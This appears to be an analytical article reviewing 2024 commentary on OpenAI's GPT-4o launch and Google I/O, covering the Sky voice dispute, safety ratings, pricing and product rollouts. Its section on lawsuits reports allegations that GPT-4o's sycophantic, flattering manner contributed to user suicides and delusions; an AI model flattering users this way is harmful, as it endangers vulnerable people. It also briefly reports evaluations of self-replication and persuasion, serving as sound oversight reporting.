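OpenAI's casting call asked for "warm, engaging" voices that sounded between 25 and 45, and did not ask for a Johansson soundalike. The agent for the actress who voiced Sky said OpenAI never mentioned Johansson or *Her*. The Post's reporters listened to brief recordings of the actress's first voice test and found her natural voice identical to Sky's. Jang said Murati alone chose the voices and Altman was abroad for much of the casting. DeepMedia, a voice-recognition company, also compared Sky with Johansson's real voice and found no match, according to IT Brew (2024).

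Much of this evidence came from OpenAI or from people it had paid, but the recordings are hard to dismiss. They don't show why OpenAI chose this actress from more than 400 submissions, but they make it very unlikely that she was imitating Johansson, or that OpenAI altered her voice or trained the product's voice on Johansson's. OpenAI's central denial was therefore probably true, and Mowshowitz's accusation of lying went too far. But OpenAI was not candid, since it was Johansson who told the public about Altman's two requests to her. Altman may simply have wanted the atmosphere of the film and preferred Johansson, even though the product already had a suitable voice.

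Mowshowitz also accused OpenAI of violating its own position, a charge that is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. In March 2024, OpenAI had written that any broad release of synthetic voices should come with a "no-go voice list" to block those "too similar to prominent figures". Mowshowitz said Johansson should have been the first name on it. OpenAI published this advice in a post about its voice-cloning tool, six months after releasing Sky, so creating the voice had not violated it. But OpenAI kept offering Sky and featured it in the May launch, despite Tiku's warning.

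### Whether Johansson had a case

Mowshowitz, who is not a lawyer, thought Johansson had a strong case and cited two precedents. In the 1980s, Ford asked the singer Bette Midler to perform in a commercial and hired an impersonator when she refused. A federal appeals court ruled that Ford could not imitate her distinctive voice without consent. In 1990, a jury awarded Tom Waits $2.475 million against the snack maker Frito-Lay and its advertising agency, which had used a singer whose stage act included imitating Waits.

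Both companies had paid someone to copy a famous singer, whereas OpenAI hired an actress before it approached Johansson, and the actress used her own voice. Mowshowitz had considered that the voice might be natural and still doubted that a jury would side with OpenAI. He gave GPT-4o some of the evidence, and its estimate of the chance of a coincidence was below 10%, but the casting dates were not yet public.

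Lawyers still saw a possible case after the Post's report. The intellectual property lawyer Mark Humphrey said a jury would probably have to decide whether people could identify Sky's voice as Johansson's. He thought Altman's post and last-minute request counted against OpenAI.

One reader replied to Mowshowitz that a company should be free to use an actor who naturally sounds like Johansson, provided it doesn't train on her recordings. Mowshowitz had argued that this would leave performers with almost no protection, because a company that holds enough auditions can find a close match for nearly anyone, then use AI to make that voice say anything at no extra cost.

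But banning natural resemblance would harm performers who happen to sound like someone famous. The Sky actress said that the backlash felt personal because "it's just my natural voice", and that people who knew her well had never compared her to Johansson. Mowshowitz asks whether a company is appropriating someone's identity and trying to fool people, which avoids some of this difficulty. By that standard, Altman's post is more damaging than the casting. Johansson is not known to have sued, so no court has settled the matter. Mowshowitz liked Altman's original idea and thought that users should be able to rent a celebrity's voice if the celebrity agreed and got paid.

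### OpenAI's safety ratings

OpenAI rates its models' dangerous capabilities before release under its Preparedness Framework. In 2024, the framework covered cybersecurity, biological and other weapons, persuasion, and the ability to act autonomously. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored no higher than "medium" in every category once safeguards were in place.

At launch, OpenAI said GPT-4o met this standard but published few details. Mowshowitz thought the ratings were probably right but wanted more transparency about the process. He judged the risk of catastrophe minimal because the model was not substantially smarter than its predecessors. He also liked OpenAI's plan to release text and images first and audio later, but warned that problems might not appear as soon as a feature arrived, because people take time to work out what they can do with it.

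OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), published that August, supports his view of the catastrophic risk. GPT-4o solved 19% of high-school-level hacking challenges, none at college level and 1% at professional level, with ten attempts at each. It also failed all 100 trials testing whether it could copy itself and keep running without help. OpenAI rated its risk "low" in every category except persuasion, which was just inside "medium".

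The staged release also proved useful. Outside testers kept examining the model until late June, weeks after the text version came out. Testers found that it occasionally began imitating the user's voice, so OpenAI added a filter to cut off any voice it had not approved.

In July 2024, a Washington Post report on the testing, carried by the Sun Journal, made Mowshowitz's wish for transparency look more justified. OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date, and testers had to fit the Preparedness evaluations into one week. One of the Post's anonymous sources said "we basically failed at the process" and that OpenAI planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe.

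A member of the preparedness team replied that a week had been enough, though "squeezed", and that OpenAI would have launched an earlier, tested version if the results had been alarming. A spokesperson denied cutting corners and promised to allow more time in future. The employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, so the report gives more reason to doubt the procedure than the ratings. Jan Leike, a leader of OpenAI's long-term safety research, had resigned days after the launch, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources it gave to safety testing.

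### Persuasion and reading emotions

Mowshowitz worried most that people would use GPT-4o on a large scale to read faces, body language and tone of voice, and would use the results to make decisions or persuade others. He thought the increase in persuasiveness "might not be small", but was content to deal with the problem if it arose.

OpenAI's tests gave little support to the part about persuasion. In a study of more than 3,800 people in the United States, recordings of GPT-4o's voice shifted political opinions 78% as much as recordings of humans did, and live conversations with it shifted them 65% as much as conversations with a person. A week later, the effects had almost vanished. Its written arguments did slightly better. They were no more persuasive than professional writing overall, but they were more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons, which led to the "medium" rating. These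 experiments covered only political opinions, so they provide little evidence about what happens when a salesperson or employer uses the model to judge someone's mood.

OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in April 2025, as CyberScoop noted, although it was the only category in which GPT-4o had scored above "low". Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that this was a mistake because language models are becoming more persuasive. An anonymous safety researcher thought it reasonable to handle the misuse of persuasion through OpenAI's terms of service, because persuasion is hard to test before release.

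Mowshowitz wrote that the EU AI Act seemed to bar any AI with emotion-reading features from businesses and schools. The rule is narrower. It prohibits using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, and selling AI for that purpose, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. A company can therefore still use GPT-4o for other tasks, such as translating letters.

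### The lawsuits over harm to users

Neither Mowshowitz's assessment nor OpenAI's framework addressed the harm that later led to litigation over GPT-4o. The framework dealt with catastrophes that could kill or severely harm many people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Mowshowitz objected to the flattery at once, but he treated it mainly as an irritation until the sycophantic update of April 2025. The system card came closer, reporting that some testers had spoken to the model as if they had formed a bond with it. One said, "This is our last day together". These cases seemed benign to OpenAI, which planned further study.

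In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI and Altman. They allege that GPT-4o's humanlike manner and sycophancy led to his death, according to Fortune (2025). Seven more lawsuits followed in November, four over suicides and three over delusions, according to Silberling's *Seven more families are now suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's role in suicides* (2025). The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, according to a second Fortune report (2025).

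The families also allege that OpenAI rushed to outpace Google's Gemini, according to San Francisco Download's *Families Sue OpenAI Over GPT-4o's Alleged Role in Suicides, Psychiatric Harm* (2026). The most specific version of this allegation is that Altman moved the launch forward so it would come a day before Google's event. The Post's sources had described a fixed May date and a single week of tests, but not a change of date. OpenAI had already updated the model by the time Raine's conversations began in September 2024, so longer testing before the launch might not have prevented what the family describes.

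OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, while the company faced eight lawsuits. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026) gives the psychological risks as the reason. But the retirement may have been routine, because OpenAI withdrew several other old models at the same time (Harrison Dupré, *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire "Reckless" Model Linked to Deaths*, 2026). The plaintiffs' claims were still allegations in April 2026, when Psychiatric Times (2026) expected more such cases. If a court held an AI company directly liable, the ruling would set a precedent for similar suits, according to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*.

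## Google I/O and the comparison with OpenAI

Mowshowitz thought hardly anyone had expected much from Google I/O, which opened the day after OpenAI's launch. Google announced "a new version of basically everything AI" in a presentation he found unexciting and hard to follow.

### What Google announced

Google wanted to show that it was keeping pace with OpenAI and Microsoft while defending its hold on search, according to Axios' *Live* (2024). McHugh-Johnson (2024) listed the company's announcements in a Google blog post called *100 things we announced at I/O 2024*.

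Customers could immediately use some of what Google announced. Developers got a public preview of Gemini 1.5 Pro, Google's best general model, and of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a new model that was smaller, faster and cheaper. That week Google also began showing AI Overviews, AI-written answers above the ordinary search results, to everyone in the United States.

Both models had a context window of a million tokens, which is how much text they could take into account at once. Demis Hassabis (2024), the head of Google DeepMind, wrote in *Gemini breaks new ground with a faster model, longer context, AI agents* that developers could join a waitlist for a version of 1.5 Pro with a window twice that size. Two million tokens is about two hours of video or 1.4 million words, according to Engadget's *Google I/O 2024* (2024). Mowshowitz could see the use of this, as he believed he had already hit the limit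 of NotebookLM, Google's tool for asking questions about your own documents, by loading in as many of his posts as he could.

Many of Google's other announcements put Gemini inside existing products. A side panel in Gmail, Docs and Google's other office software would summarize messages and answer questions, and paying customers were to get it the following month. On Android phones, Gemini would answer questions about the video or PDF on the screen, and a small model running on the phone would warn users during a call that sounded like a scam. Ask Photos would search a user's pictures to answer questions like "what is my license plate number again?" Mowshowitz had kept few photographs because he could never find anything among them, and the feature made him want to take more.

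Google also announced two conversational assistants. Gemini Live would let subscribers talk to Gemini on their phones and interrupt it. Project Astra was a prototype that could also see through a camera, and Hassabis said some of its abilities would reach Google's products "later this year".

### The Astra demonstration

In Google's main video, a woman walks around an office, pointing her phone at things and asking Astra about them. Astra explains code on a monitor and identifies which part of London she is in from the view through a window. When she asks where she left her glasses, it tells her, although she had not mentioned them before. She puts them on and asks about a diagram on a whiteboard.

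The glasses are the most interesting part because Astra had to recall something no longer in view. Hassabis explained that the prototype continuously encodes video frames, combines them with the user's speech into one timeline of events, and stores the result for quick lookup. Processing most of the scene before the user asks anything also saves time.

Google said it had filmed the demonstration in real time. Mowshowitz took this as a response to an earlier loss of trust. In December 2023, Google had released a video in which Gemini seemed to chat about what it saw, but the company had given the model still images and written prompts. He called some of the earlier demonstrations "(partially) faked", though he said they were not far outside industry norms.

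He did not think Google had faked this one, but he cautioned that nobody outside the company knew how much it had tested the questions in advance or how many attempts it had discarded. A system that succeeds one time in ten can look flawless in a single unedited take. He also thought most of the tasks weren't very useful, and that in another clip Astra might have left out a step when explaining an espresso machine.

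Mowshowitz considered Astra's low latency confirmed, although Hassabis gave no figure to compare with OpenAI's average of 320 milliseconds. Even so, he suspected that Astra was padding the start of its replies while it worked out the answer. He quotes Robert Lukoszko, who had similarly suggested that GPT-4o might use a fast, weak model to say "Sure" or "Of course" while the main model prepared the rest. Lukoszko dropped the idea after watching GPT-4o respond to a request to sing.

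### The price of Gemini 1.5 Flash

Mowshowitz lists Flash at $0.35 per million input tokens and $0.53 per million output tokens, for prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. He compares this with $0.25 and $1.25 for Claude 3 Haiku, Anthropic's small model, and concludes that Flash should be "roughly 10% cheaper" in typical use.

Whether that is right depends on how much the model writes relative to how much it reads. Flash cost 10 cents more than Haiku per million tokens read and 72 cents less per million written, so it was cheaper once the output exceeded about 14% of the input. The saving reached 10% at about one token written for every five read. That ratio is a reasonable guess for summarizing or answering letters, but a customer who wanted one-line answers about long documents would have paid more for Flash.

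The output price was wrong, however. In late May, developers noticed that Google had changed it from $0.53 to $1.05, and Logan Kilpatrick, who led Google's AI products for developers, said the first figure had been a typo, according to ITC.ua (2024). Google's *Gemini 1.5 Flash price drop with tuning rollout complete, and more* later announced a 71% cut in the output price, to $0.30, which implies a starting price of about $1.03, close to the corrected figure.

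At $1.05, Flash was cheaper than Haiku only if the output was more than half as long as the input. The table shows prices for the same job used earlier for GPT-4o, with a million tokens of letters as input and 200,000 tokens of replies as output.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the example job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | $0.25 | $1.25 | $0.50 |
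| Gemini 1.5 Flash, price first listed | $0.35 | $0.53 | $0.46 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, corrected price | $0.35 | $1.05 | $0.56 |
| GPT-4o mini, July 2024 | $0.15 | $0.60 | $0.27 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 12 August 2024 | $0.075 | $0.30 | $0.14 |

The job therefore cost 12% more on Flash than on Haiku, not 9% less. Few customers can have lost money over the mistake, since Google didn't announce the start of billing for Flash until the model's stable release, in *Gemini 1.5 Pro and 1.5 Flash GA, 1.5 Flash tuning support*.

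The comparison was soon out of date. OpenAI released GPT-4o mini in July at less than half of Flash's input price, and Google responded by cutting Flash's price in August, according to Neowin's *Google slashes Gemini 1.5 Flash prices, igniting LLM price war* (2024). Willison (2024), in *Gemini 1.5 Flash price drop*, called the competition among these small models "red hot". Within three months of I/O, the example job on Flash cost about a quarter of what it cost on Haiku.

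Among the larger models, Gemini 1.5 Pro cost $3.50 per million input tokens, 30% less than GPT-4o. Mowshowitz calls GPT-4o "much larger" in this comparison, but neither company had published its model's size. Price is weak evidence of size because it also depends on the company's hardware, its margins and how badly it wants customers.

### Who won the week

Mowshowitz said Google's list covered everything except making the model smarter, and he had said much the same about GPT-4o. Hassabis, though, claimed that Google had improved 1.5 Pro at coding, reasoning and following instructions. Mowshowitz called the gains marginal and found the figures shown on stage nearly useless, because Google didn't explain what they measured.

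Mowshowitz thought Google had announced more and could put its AI in front of people who already used Gmail, Android and Search. He thought OpenAI had a better top model and was ahead on tone of voice and singing. He also expected OpenAI to release its new features sooner, "within a few weeks". He gave it little credit for live translation or tutoring, because Google's Astra, if it worked, could presumably do both.

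For Mowshowitz, the most important difference was that customers could already use GPT-4o and check its speed and price. He described much of what else the two companies announced as houses built on demonstrations and promises: "In other words, sand. We shall see." He declined to name a winner.

Mowshowitz thought people were judging Google and OpenAI by different standards. They had welcomed OpenAI's demonstrations warmly but were much cooler toward similar work from Google. He considered OpenAI's demonstrations unimpressive if the company had picked its best ones. The cheerful voice in Google's videos also grated on him, though at first it seemed slightly less bad than OpenAI's.

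Om Malik, a writer and investor in San Francisco, thought OpenAI was the clear winner. In *How OpenAI Stole Google's Thunder*, published on 16 May, he called OpenAI's short event a masterclass in public relations, while Google "threw a lot of spaghetti at the wall". He had watched Google's keynote twice and still couldn't pick out one amazing moment, though he considered it one of the company's most coherent in recent years. He concluded that the best Google could now hope for was to be a "swift imitator".

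Malik admitted that the comparison was unfair, because OpenAI was launching a product and Google was hosting a conference for developers. His evidence is also mostly about presentation. He wrote that GPT-4o had solved real-time translation, based on a demonstration that Mowshowitz thought was too easy to be a good test. Google had also released Gemini 1.0, which it built from the start to handle several kinds of data, five months before GPT-4o, so "imitator" fits badly.

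Google's reach was the best argument in its favor. Circle to Search, a feature for looking up whatever is on a phone's screen, was already on more than 100 million Android devices, and McHugh-Johnson wrote that Google expected to double that by the end of the year. Jim Fan, an Nvidia researcher, made a similar point about OpenAI's prospects, predicting that whichever company won a place on Apple's phones would "win big time". Mowshowitz agreed that an assistant built properly into a phone could be worth changing phones for. He thought Google had an advantage on Android, but that OpenAI could still compete there because the system is open to other companies' apps.

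Two weeks later, he complained that Google had had an impressive day and "everyone ignored it" to talk about GPT-4o. His own habits help to explain why, since Gemini was not yet his first choice. He used GPT-4o when he wanted speed and Claude Opus when he cared most about quality. He kept Gemini for a few purposes where Google had real advantages, such as very long documents and tasks involving its other products.

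### AI Overviews and ordinary search

Google said that Search would soon handle questions with several parts, such as a request for the best yoga or pilates studios in Boston, with their introductory offers and the walking time from Beacon Hill. Mowshowitz thought this could be very useful, but he argued that someone with a ten-part question should ask Gemini or a rival, and that someone who types a few words into Google usually wants a list of pages. He wrote "don't take my search from me" and was pleased that Google was adding a "Web" filter that showed only text links.

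About a week after the launch, people began sharing absurd AI Overviews. One recommended adding glue to pizza so the cheese would stick. Another told users to eat rocks, and Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* confirmed that the feature was recommending one to three a day.

Google explained the errors on 30 May in *AI Overviews*. The model was summarizing pages that the search engine had found, so the quality of its answers depended on those pages. Hardly anyone had asked how many rocks to eat, and one of the few pages on the subject was a satirical article that a geology software company had republished. The advice about glue came from a joke on a discussion forum. Google said it had since made more than a dozen changes, including better detection of nonsensical questions and less use of satire and forum posts.

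Some of the worst examples were fake. Quartz reported that an AI Overview had suggested a depressed user jump off the Golden Gate Bridge. But Google said the dangerous answers about depression never appeared, and Mowshowitz also treated the bridge answer as fake.

Mowshowitz considered the ridicule of AI Overviews "largely justified" and could not remember ChatGPT being this stupid. He thought Google should meet a higher standard in Search than in Gemini, because Search users are less sophisticated. But he didn't think Google had to withdraw the feature, because it had labeled the answers clearly, ordinary search results also contain errors, and funny screenshots don't show how often the feature fails. He tried to find out by having GPT-4o invent silly questions, but none of them produced an AI Overview.

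Google's statistics do not settle this either. Google reported policy violations on fewer than one in seven million unique queries, but that figure covers harmful or obscene answers, not false ones. It also said that AI Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, the extracts it already showed above some results, but gave no accuracy rate for either.

Mowshowitz blamed the need to search, choose sources and write an answer almost instantly and at very little cost. He suggested having a Gemini model check whether each answer seemed reasonable, or reviewing the answers to common queries in advance. Advance review would have protected most users, as he said, but it would have missed the answer about rocks, since hardly anyone had asked about them before the screenshot spread. The Gemini check might have caught it. His original complaint looks stronger after this episode, because a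 list of links would have let readers see that the advice came from a satirical article or a joking stranger.

### What the companies delivered

Most of the "sand" turned into products, though several arrived late.

| Feature | Promise in May 2024 | Release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o voice | Test version for subscribers "in the coming weeks" | Small test group in July 2024, most subscribers from September |
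| GPT-4o video | Selected developers in the coming weeks | ChatGPT subscribers from December 2024 |
| GPT-4o image generation | Samples, with no date | March 2025 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with 2 million tokens | Waitlist immediately, wider access later in 2024 | All developers in June 2024 |
| Gemini Live | Subscribers in the coming months | August 2024 |
| Astra's camera features | Some in Google products later in 2024 | Gemini Live from March 2025 |
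| Ask Photos | Gradual release over the coming months | Some US users from September 2024 |

OpenAI did not get its features out much faster than Google, as Mowshowitz had expected. OpenAI had said voice would arrive in the "coming weeks", but a small group got it after 11 weeks and most subscribers waited more than four months. Gemini Live reached its first paying customers two weeks after OpenAI's test began, but Google offered it to English-speaking subscribers on Android generally, so more people may have had Google's version first. OpenAI released live video about three months before Google.

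Google kept to its timetable except for the camera features, but its promises were less precise than OpenAI's, and a deadline of "over the coming months" is hard to miss. Google paused the rollout of Ask Photos in June 2025 to improve its speed and quality, then resumed it later that month. It is also hard to tell from a release date whether a product matches its demonstration. Neowin's *OpenAI announces new improvements for ChatGPT Advanced Voice Mode* reports that users generally liked OpenAI's new voice mode but complained that it interrupted them.

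### GPT-4o and Astra since then

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, restored it within days for paying customers after they protested, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Astra remained a prototype, and Google released its abilities through other products. Google added camera and screen sharing to Gemini Live, and by May 2025 it offered both features free on Android phones and iPhones.

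OpenAI's GPT-4o voice mode stayed in ChatGPT for several months after the text model was removed. On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began replacing it with GPT-Live, a change that *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes. The older system waited for silence before it replied, so it could mistake a pause for the end of a sentence and interrupt. GPT-Live listens while it speaks and decides many times a second whether to talk, wait or stop. In OpenAI's tests, people strongly preferred GPT-Live in conversations of five to ten minutes.

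GPT-Live still handles sound directly, but it relies on a second model for harder questions, unlike the single network that OpenAI promoted in 2024. OpenAI can now replace that second model whenever it has a better one. GPT-Live did not support video or screen sharing at launch, so OpenAI kept the older voice modes available for people who wanted those features.
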